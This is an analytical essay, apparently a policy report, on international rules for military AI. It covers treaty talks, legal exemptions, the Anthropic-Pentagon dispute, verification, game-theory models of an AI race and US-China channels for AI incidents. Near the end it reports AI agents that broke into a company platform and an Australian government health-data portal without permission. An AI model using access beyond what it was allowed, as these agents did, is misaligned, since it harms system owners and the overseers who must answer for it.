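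The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Suppose that only states with autonomous weapons would block a treaty, and that each has an independent 30 per cent chance of doing so. If five states have the weapons, the treaty has a 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, chance of passing. If ten have them, the chance is about 3 per cent. The numbers in this example are invented, but under the consensus rule each additional army that adopts the weapons adds a possible veto, so delaying a treaty while they spread makes it harder to pass.

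The conference ended in a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties instead agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because the parties had moved from discussion to drafting, and the conference's Swiss president agreed. Critics saw another delay. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International, who described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and, according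 to Anews, pointed out that 163 states had voted in a UN committee for negotiations the month before.

The critics have the better case so far. The mandate is new, but the experts must still reach consensus, so Russia can block agreement in 2028 as it did in 2026. The convention's record is also poor. Bot Mutiny repeats the Guardian's observation that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, although its parties adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as other states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008, but the main producers could then refuse to join.

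States that have a weapon do not always oppose limits on it. Ukraine uses drones more heavily than almost any other country, and China is a major developer of military AI, yet the Guardian's account lists both among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. According to the same account, as relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the developers that preferred a non-binding agreement, though France also sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

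A state should favour a treaty if it fears its enemies' weapons more than it values its own. Ukraine, which faces a larger enemy, may well do so. China may have less to lose from a treaty than its position suggests, because the ban it proposed in 2022 was so narrow. Support for "a protocol" therefore reveals little until the parties agree on what it would prohibit.

### Secrecy and exemptions

Governments have agreed on binding rules for civilian AI but have mostly left their armed forces out of them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act therefore still covers an image-recognition system that a company sells to both border police and an army. A separate version made only for the army falls outside the Act, but the Act applies if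 the army later lends that version to the police.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to other activities that protect their national security, though in those activities they must still respect international law, including their human-rights obligations, and their own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that uses AI to sort intercepted messages may therefore be exempt from the convention's specific duties, but older human-rights treaties still bind it.

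Despite these exemptions, soldiers must still follow the laws of war, which require them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. But those laws were written before anyone had to decide how much testing a targeting program needs or who must keep a record of its errors. Civilian rules are beginning to answer such questions for hospitals and banks, but because of the exemptions, those rules don't apply to armies.

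Secrecy can also weaken the rules. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but not to publish the result. Two armies could review similar weapons and reach opposite conclusions without knowing it. Outsiders often can't tell whether an attack broke a rule on human control.

Removing the exemptions would not necessarily help. Many governments would probably have refused to join a convention that opened their intelligence services to outside scrutiny, and a treaty limited to civilian uses of AI still protects the people those uses affect. But the exemptions mean that negotiators of any military agreement have to start almost from the beginning, with fewer shared standards and much less information.

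### Limits set by developers

Some of the most specific limits on military AI have come from companies. Anthropic supplied its Claude model to the US defence department (now also called the Department of War), but its terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits conflicted with the "any lawful use" clause the department had wanted in its AI contracts since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court record, reports that the secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the clause, which it refused to do.

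In early March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a label the government has normally kept for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. As a result, the department removed Claude from its own systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the armed forces.

Anthropic challenged both decisions in court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation as "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

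The rulings can stand together because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate one. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covers a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its own restrictions.

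Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, so the second designation stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

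The department has a serious argument, because an elected government answers for how a country fights, and a commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to ask whether a supplier approves. Company limits are also a poor substitute for law, since they apply only to one company's product, the company can change them, and it may not be able to see what a secret user does. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the department may buy from another supplier, which the California ruling does not prevent.

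Anthropic argued, in part, that present models are not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. Tests could settle that claim at least partly, but the contract term "any lawful use" gives the Pentagon no reason to settle it before use. Under that term, the law is the only outside limit, and in Geneva the US government resisted making that law more specific. The Pentagon's own directive on human judgement remains, but the Pentagon can revise it.

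The dispute may also affect other companies, which have seen that a supplier that holds to such limits can lose military contracts and customers who work for the armed forces. A court has also ruled that the government may not punish a company for speaking about such limits. A company that wants to influence military AI may conclude that lobbying for a law is safer than writing limits into its own terms.

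### The race as an argument against regulation

Governments can also weaken rules at home if they believe that safety regulation helps a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to win a race. At a summit in Paris in 2025, US Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and said in the same speech that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, which some supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law.

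Abiri thinks sacrificing regulation to develop AI faster makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation seriously slows development, and moving faster makes a country safer on balance.

Against the first argument, Abiri points to the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score on a public test does not show how many copies of a system a country can run or how well its army uses them. A short lead is also easier to lose. Rules that delay a country by three months would leave it nine months ahead if it started with a twelve-month lead, but a month behind if it started with a two-month lead. Abiri's figures suggest that a lead matters less than politicians think, but they also imply that a delay could more easily change who is in front. The outcome depends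 on how much a country could do with a few months' advantage, which the scenario writers dispute.

Much of the research on the second assumption comes from environmental regulation, where studies have generally found small effects on competitiveness and sometimes helpful innovation. Those findings may not apply to AI. The burden surely also varies from rule to rule, since a safety test that takes two weeks causes much less delay than a licence that takes a year.

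The third part of the argument is the strongest. Abiri describes threats that faster development makes worse, including cyberattacks, wider access to biological weapons and, later, AI that nobody can control. Some safeguards help the country that adopts them whatever its rival does, so the race doesn't justify deregulation in these cases. If American laboratories must screen orders for dangerous DNA, Americans are safer even if China has no such rule.

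Other safeguards work only if both sides adopt them. An army that spends a year testing an autonomous system may be at a disadvantage against one that deploys immediately. Abiri's conclusion that the only way to win is not to play applies much better to safeguards that work when one side adopts them alone. To adopt the others, a government would need some assurance about its rival, and deregulation makes that assurance harder to provide. Domestic regulators would supply many of the definitions, accident reports and trained inspectors that an international agreement needs, and without regulators a government can't be sure what its own companies are doing.

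### Why compliance is hard to check

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why that assurance is hard to give for AI in particular. States have managed to limit some technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe think the difficulty of limiting such a technology depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

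Limits on military AI could be hard to verify because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is used in so many fields. Warships are easy to tell from ferries, so a rival can count them from a distance. Inspectors have to enter nuclear sites, but nuclear technology has few uses, so a visit to a power station reveals little about the country's tanks or car factories. With AI, the same model may plan deliveries for a supermarket and for an army. To find out which it does, inspectors might need to see its code, its training data and how people use it, which would reveal commercial secrets and perhaps the weaknesses of many weapons at once.

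The problem can be written as a simple condition. Let N be the access inspectors need to detect cheating, and T the most access a state can tolerate without endangering its security. An agreement that others can check is possible only if

N ≤ T.

Inspectors need more access to verify an agreement when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, and states will tolerate less access when the technology is built into many other systems. Vaynman and Volpe call cases where no level of access satisfies both sides the "dead zone" of arms control. Better relations between governments might make states tolerate a little more access, but Vaynman and Volpe doubt the increase would be enough for AI.

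AI may also make other weapons harder to limit by treaty, because they become harder to tell apart from civilian technology. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it can look much like a cargo vessel. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, armed forces quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, and new software could make such conversions even faster.

The theory is persuasive about limits on what AI models can do, but it proves less about AI governance as a whole, because some agreements don't require inspecting a model. For example, monitors might count chips in large data centres, which would reveal the scale of a programme but not its code. States have also accepted some rules without inspectors, including the convention's ban on blinding lasers. A state that breaks that ban risks exposure mainly through the victims' injuries. Autonomous attacks leave no such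 distinctive evidence, so a similar rule against them would be harder to enforce, but not necessarily worthless.

### Separating military AI through a cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to govern by deliberately designing it to look different from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel", a small group that sets common standards for AI in weapons and denies benefits to outsiders who ignore those standards. Members might put verifiable digital marks in military systems, run them on special chips and separate networks, or require them to show how they reach a decision. An inspector could then recognise a military system without studying every civilian one.

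Governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, and kept space rockets above ground. They did this for practical reasons, but it also made the two easy to tell apart.

The proposed cartel would resemble the group of countries that controls nuclear exports, whose members set stricter terms for outsiders. States that wanted advanced military AI or a security guarantee would have to accept its standards. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices, keep access to important markets, or get state help with compliance costs.

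A mark identifies only the systems whose owners chose to comply, so a secret weapon without one would look civilian. The standards therefore help only if somebody can catch unmarked systems, which is part of the original problem. Marks would still make cheating more complicated for an army that has trained and equipped itself around the approved systems. But an enemy might use the marks to find targets or to copy a friendly system's signature.

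A cartel's membership would also be hard to settle. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one country could control AI because development has spread too widely, and they cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek despite American limits on chip exports. For the same reason, a cartel would struggle to control AI without Chinese companies and probably Russia's government, but each new member would make agreement harder. Many of the states that asked for a treaty in Geneva would be left out, and they would have good reason to see the cartel as a club of the countries that had blocked one.

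The paper also gives three conditions for success. A state must not be able to gain a large or lasting advantage by cheating, the first country to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its rivals, and the standards must not expose valuable company secrets. These conditions fit a world in which several countries advance at about the same pace. In "Hyperpower", one of the five Canadian scenarios, the leader would have little reason to join and the others could not make it stay.

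The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests another obstacle to a cartel. Armies want commercial models because they are good and relatively cheap, and they want few restrictions on using them. A cartel would ask them to pay for a separate class of systems. They might accept that if their rivals did the same, since they would then be at less of a disadvantage, but the Pentagon is now asking its suppliers for fewer restrictions.

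### Is AI worse placed than every earlier case?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper that its sole author wrote with help from AI, is much more pessimistic. It compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight conditions and finds AI worse placed on every one.

| Condition | Earlier weapons, according to Dasdan | AI, according to Dasdan | Weak point |
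|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Military only, from limited to high | Extreme, military and economic | A rule on one use gives up only part of this value |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Impossible | Industry uses chlorine everywhere, but its use as a weapon is illegal |
| Verification | Visible facilities or materials | Invisible software | The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and big AI models need big data centres |
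| Reputation | Taboo or stigma | Prestige | Prestige from leading in AI need not extend to weapons that kill without human control |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate to very high | Low | The paper itself puts frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None | A weapon with a human operator can often replace an autonomous one |
| Time to respond | Decades | Years | See below |
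| Economic and military aims coincide | No | Yes | Largely repeats the first two conditions |

Whether an AI treaty would take longer than the nuclear one did depends on the starting point. Dasdan counts 26 years for nuclear weapons, from 1942 to the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, and dates modern AI from about 2012. An AI treaty that took as long would arrive in about 2038. The greater worry is that AI may change faster than nuclear weapons did, so a treaty could be out of date when it came into force.

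A bigger weakness is that Dasdan compares AI only with weapons that he counts as successes for arms control. Without failures in the sample, nobody can tell which of the eight conditions mattered, or whether a technology needs all of them or just two. Some of the successes were also less secure than the table implies. After signing the ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

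Four of the paper's conditions (strategic value, dual use, the lack of substitutes, and the convergence of economic and military aims) follow largely from AI being useful for almost everything. Counting them separately makes the result look more decisive than it is. The paper also combines its scores for such problems into a "Tragedy Index", on which advanced AI scores about 3,981. If leaders discount the danger of catastrophe, the score falls to about 1,000, comparable to that of climate change. Because one assumption about leaders' beliefs can change the score fourfold, four digits imply more precision than the index has.

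Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as confirmation. Despite years of international talks on weapons, both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, and one estimate put Ukraine's production at 4.5 million in 2025. But those talks concerned autonomous weapons, and most of the drones had human pilots. No treaty limited the number of drones, so the war did not test whether states would obey one. It does show how little restraint to expect from states fighting for survival, which is a good reason to agree on rules before a war.

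Dasdan writes that stopping military AI would require stopping economic AI, which no government would accept. That is probably true of a ban on capable models, but a state could obey a rule that forbids one use, such as letting software launch a nuclear weapon, and still use AI in every factory and most of its army.

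## How could military use of AI bring international rules about?

Rivals have agreed on limits before, including on weapons their armed forces wanted. Sometimes they agreed because both sides feared an accident that neither could contain, or because each knew the other could destroy it. Sometimes commanders wanted weapons that behaved predictably, or a crisis frightened leaders into accepting limits they had refused a year earlier. Military AI could create all of these pressures. Earlier agreements give some idea of what each pressure can achieve and how often an agreement changes what armed forces do.

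### Four precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet leaders needed hours to send, decode and translate a letter, and Kennedy received a second, harsher letter from Khrushchev before he had answered the first. Eight months later, the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link. It specified the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the teletype machines at each end. They agreed on the hotline quickly partly because it limited no weapons and required little trust. It still changed how they behaved. In the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Washington used it to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the fighting.

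Limits on strategic arms took longer. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had about as many long-range land-based missiles as the United States, and neither country could expect to survive a nuclear war. In 1972 the two countries froze the number of missile launchers and restricted defences against missiles. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines from satellites. But the agreement didn't cover warheads, so both sides put several on each missile, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. A limit on AI chips could similarly push the competition into better algorithms.

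States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them widely, although the United States was developing one that soldiers could carry and a Chinese company was offering another for sale. The weapons would have added little to what a rifle could do, and the Red Cross had publicised what they would do to soldiers on either side. The ban is also narrow, covering only lasers designed to blind people permanently and still allowing those that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle. The Pentagon cancelled its portable weapon in 1995, China and Russia joined the ban, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

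The landmine ban came about after talks that required consensus produced only weak limits in 1996. Canada then invited willing states to write their own treaty, and 122 signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. Members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and for many years even the United States hardly used landmines. But Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, and by early 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

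| Agreement | Fear of accidents | Mutual vulnerability | Could armies do without the weapon? | Shock | What armed forces did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Strong | Present, but unequal | No weapon to give up | Cuban crisis | Used the link in later crises |
| 1972 strategic arms limits | Some | Strong | They kept what they had | None recent | Stopped adding launchers, added warheads |
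| 1995 laser ban | Little | Soldiers on all sides | Yes | None | Mostly stayed away from the weapon |
| 1997 landmine ban | Little | Little | Most members thought so | Years of civilian injuries | Destroyed stocks, until some felt threatened |

The only condition common to all four agreements was that they required little of the armies that joined. This makes a general ban on autonomous weapons less likely, because such weapons help armies cope with jamming and a shortage of soldiers. Narrow rules, such as a ban on weapons that nobody can switch off, have a better chance.

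Commanders also have their own reasons to want some control over automated weapons. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which can fire automatically, shot down a British and an American jet and killed three airmen. After the first loss, commanders themselves decided to keep launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing, but a second loss followed. An army has little reason to care whether the enemy's weapons are reliable, however, unless a malfunction could start a war. Commanders' demands therefore tend to produce testing rules at home and common standards among allies. They are more likely to lead to rules between rivals in fields such as nuclear warning, where one side's error could kill people on both sides.

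### What the nuclear comparison gets wrong

Most hopes for AI treaties are based on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. Critics of the comparison point to AI's many civilian uses, the difficulty of detecting software, the large role of private companies, and the uncertain pace of progress.

People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, which is probably its most important difference from nuclear weapons as a source of shared fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew that a hydrogen bomb would destroy a city, but an American and a Chinese leader may not even agree that losing control of advanced AI is possible.

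Nuclear history also suggests that a shock may lead rivals to negotiate, but that the country that is behind will still consider whether the rules would keep it behind. Hatz describes the years from 1944 to 1951, when the atomic bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The most ambitious was the American Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Cold War tensions, secrecy and domestic politics also eroded the initial support.

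The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did much better, which the same work attributes to mutual vulnerability. By then the two superpowers could destroy each other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* goes further and argues that parity between the United States and China is probably a condition for progress on AI rules. It puts the American lead at about seven months, or 2.7 per cent in model performance, and regards so small a gap as good news. But in 1962 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and the two still agreed on the hotline the following year. Even without parity, the Soviet Union could kill millions of Americans. For AI, then,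 how badly each country could hurt the other, or be hurt by the other's accident, probably matters more than whose model scores higher. A close race is also dangerous, since each side may cut corners to get ahead.

The same essay says that effective rules may come only after a major crisis, when it may be too late to recall models that anyone can download. Waiting is more dangerous with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because a country that wanted a bomb after Hiroshima still had to spend years enriching uranium or producing plutonium, while someone with a copy of a dangerous model needs only computers to run it.

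Hatz still defends comparing AI with nuclear weapons, because researchers can learn from the comparison without assuming that the two are alike. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ, that is also useful to know.

### A race that both sides might want to stop

A simple game can show how likely a catastrophe must seem before rivals stop racing. Suppose that two states can each race towards a decisive AI system or pause. Winning is worth 100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 50 to each before counting the risk of catastrophe. If either state races, there is a probability r of a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by 1,000. A joint pause is worth 0.

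If both states race, each can expect 50 − 1,000r. If only one races, it can expect 100 − 1,000r, and the one that paused can expect −1,000r.

| Chance of catastrophe (r) | Both race | Race alone | Pause alone | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 | 70 | −30 | 0 |
| 7% | −20 | 30 | −70 | 0 |
| 15% | −100 | −50 | −150 | 0 |

Below 5 per cent, both states prefer racing together to a joint pause. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both prefer the joint pause, but each would gain by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone won't solve it. Above 10 per cent, even a state that races alone expects to lose, so each will pause if it is sure the other will too.

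It has to be sure because pausing alone is still the worst outcome. The danger remains and the rival gets the prize. If a state thinks the other will pause with probability q, it should pause too when

q ≥ 50 / (1,000r − 50).

At a 12 per cent risk, a government needs to be about 71 per cent confident in its rival. At 15 per cent it needs 50 per cent confidence, and at 30 per cent only 20 per cent. Two governments that deeply distrust each other could therefore still stop if both were frightened enough.

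Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a richer model. Their preprint, published in May, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers. The surveys record opinions, so the number is a reasonable assumption and no more than that. In the model, a state will join a rival's pause when

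C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) (1 − e^(−B)) (1 − P) − 1.

C is the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning, and W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. The chance that a state that wins by racing avoids catastrophe is s, which is 0.85. P is the state's chance of winning if both sides behave alike. B measures how much racing improves a state's chance of winning, and falls as the technology becomes more uncertain.

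For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6 at the lower of the paper's two levels of uncertainty. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race. Above that, a joint pause can hold, but so can a joint race. Each state will pause even if the other races only when the harm reaches about 8.9 times the value of winning. At the higher level of uncertainty, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can count on winning by racing.

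In the small game, the loss from a catastrophe is 10 times the value of the prize, yet at a 15 per cent risk a state will still pause only if there is at least an even chance that its rival will too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state would pause whatever its rival did, because only the winner can cause a catastrophe and a careful state might still win and keep everyone safe. In the small game, one reckless state is enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it loses. This may be closer to the truth if a dangerous system can escape from a laboratory that is losing the race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might go on to build its own system, but leave this for later work.

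States also give up less in the model's "pause" than they would in a real moratorium, because one of them still ends up with safe superintelligence and the advantage that comes with it. Both therefore always prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and the case in which both would rather race (below 5 per cent in the small game) disappears. Leaders who expected a moratorium to postpone the benefits for twenty years would face a much harder choice.

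The model also helps to assess the argument about parity. Suppose one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both race. It will pause alone once the harm from a catastrophe is about equal to the value of victory, because its lead lets it slow down. The state behind keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.7 times that value, and above this level a joint pause is the only stable outcome. Under parity, a joint pause can hold once the harm is 1.6 times the value of victory, but a joint race also remains possible at much higher levels of harm than when one state leads. Parity therefore helps governments if they can coordinate and is dangerous if they can't.

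Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger of uncontrolled AI is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In November 2026 he called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The fears of researchers and voters affect the race only if they influence the few people who decide whether to continue it.

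In the first game of *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but self-interest leads each to sabotage the other. Repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the possibility of wonder weapons each make this worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish a cheat in the next round. A likely reason is that a state that expects AGI to settle the contest doesn't expect a next round.

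Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues the wrong goals. This agrees with Roussel and colleagues' main point that restraint depends on a danger the winner can't escape. The length of the period also matters, because a risk of 1 per cent a year, which looks too low to justify a pause in the small game, adds up to more than 10 per cent by the eleventh year of a race.

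### If the two states disagree about the danger

Both states in the small game know r. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both sides know the cost of a catastrophe, and leave differing beliefs to later research. But the two governments would probably disagree, which changes the result a good deal.

Suppose that state A thinks the risk is 15 per cent and state B thinks it is 7 per cent. A would pause if B did, but B would race whatever A did. By B's estimate, if A pauses, B gets 30 by racing and 0 by pausing; if A races, B gets −20 by racing and −70 by pausing. A knows this and races too, because it expects −100 from racing and −150 from pausing alone. Both states expect to lose by racing and would have preferred a joint pause, but one state's scepticism is enough to prevent it, however frightened the other is.

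A could still persuade B to pause by offering something in return. A expects to gain 100 from replacing a joint race with a joint pause, and B needs a little more than 30 to outweigh the temptation to cheat. If the two value things alike, A could offer B access to chips or markets worth 40 and still be much better off. B would need over 70 if it thought the risk was only 3 per cent. In either case, A should provide the access only if it can check that B has paused, and B may pretend to be less worried than it is to get a better offer.

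If state A doesn't know how state B sees the risk, A needs at least an even chance that B will pause before it pauses itself. Talks can help even when they produce no limits, because each side learns how worried the other is. Shared tests would help more, since anyone can claim to be alarmed and a rival may suspect a trick to slow it down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If that happens, their estimates of the risk may converge. But they could converge on a low estimate, in which case both would race with fewer misgivings.

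### What Washington and Beijing have said about human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, but it probably did not change either country's procedures. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop, and there was no public sign that China planned anything else. Letting software launch a nuclear weapon has such a small benefit for a state, given the risk, that each country would probably refrain even if the other did not.

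The statement also covers only the final decision, not software that sorts warnings, estimates the odds of an attack and ranks possible responses beforehand. A rule about those earlier steps would do more to address false alarms, but it would require both militaries to reveal how their warning systems work.

Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi seemed to extend the principle. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions and AI should not authorise major operations alone. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

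Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. If a single approval can cover a week of strikes by autonomous drones, almost any army already meets a requirement for human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. So far the understanding has produced only statements, and only one government has made them publicly.

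### Runaway agents and the incident channel

The agreement on AI incidents has a stronger basis because it followed real incidents. Several times in 2026, AI developers' own agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) got into outside computer systems without permission. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two cases involving OpenAI models. In one, hundreds of agents broke into another company's platform, and in the other, an agent entered an Australian government health-data portal.

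Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. The 1963 hotline addressed a similar problem, but here the government giving the assurance might not know what its own company's software had done.

According to the Arabic news site Arab48, Bessent said the United States and China had discussed risks including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups before their leaders met in Washington that September. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which nearly match, but the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese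 one uses "AI". The White House had said that the two leaders agreed to use Trump's term.

The American text of the announcement leaves out most of what a working channel needs, including a definition of an incident and the name of the office that would answer a call. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, said both governments would first have to require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the process. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought both leaders should hear quickly about anything involving nuclear command.

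The channel could start to change behaviour through these details. A company that must report a runaway agent to its government within a day has to keep records and watch its systems more closely, even if the channel is never used. But a government may not want to admit that an American or Chinese agent has broken into something important, particularly if the method would be useful to its own spies. The 1963 memorandum avoided this problem by not requiring either side to disclose anything.

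The dialogue has moved a little further than the channel. Its first round took place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, and that the two sides set the next round for 27 November. As of late November there was no public report that this round had taken place, although Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen the week before. Earlier talks give some reason for caution, since American and Chinese officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before Biden left office.

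Placing AI in the trade talks gives it powerful sponsors, but the officers who would handle a military clash meet separately. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and held talks later that month on encounters at sea and in the air. If an autonomous Chinese boat rammed an American ship, officials might not know whether to use the naval channel or the one for AI. The two governments could easily settle this in advance.

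Governments have to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis involves AI. Regular contact between the same technical staff would probably help more than another meeting of presidents, since those staff would be the first to judge whether the other side's explanation made sense.

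The incidents led governments to talk, but not to do more. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China felt the same, while Xi called for human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

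A worse incident might change that. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he expects fatal AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces a rethink. He would like governments to work out beforehand how AI errors could start or prolong a war. That preparation would make it easier to agree on rules after a shock. The Cuban missile crisis quickly led to a modest measure that diplomats already knew how to carry out, while the Baruch Plan would have required transforming world politics and was never adopted.

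### Declarations by coalitions

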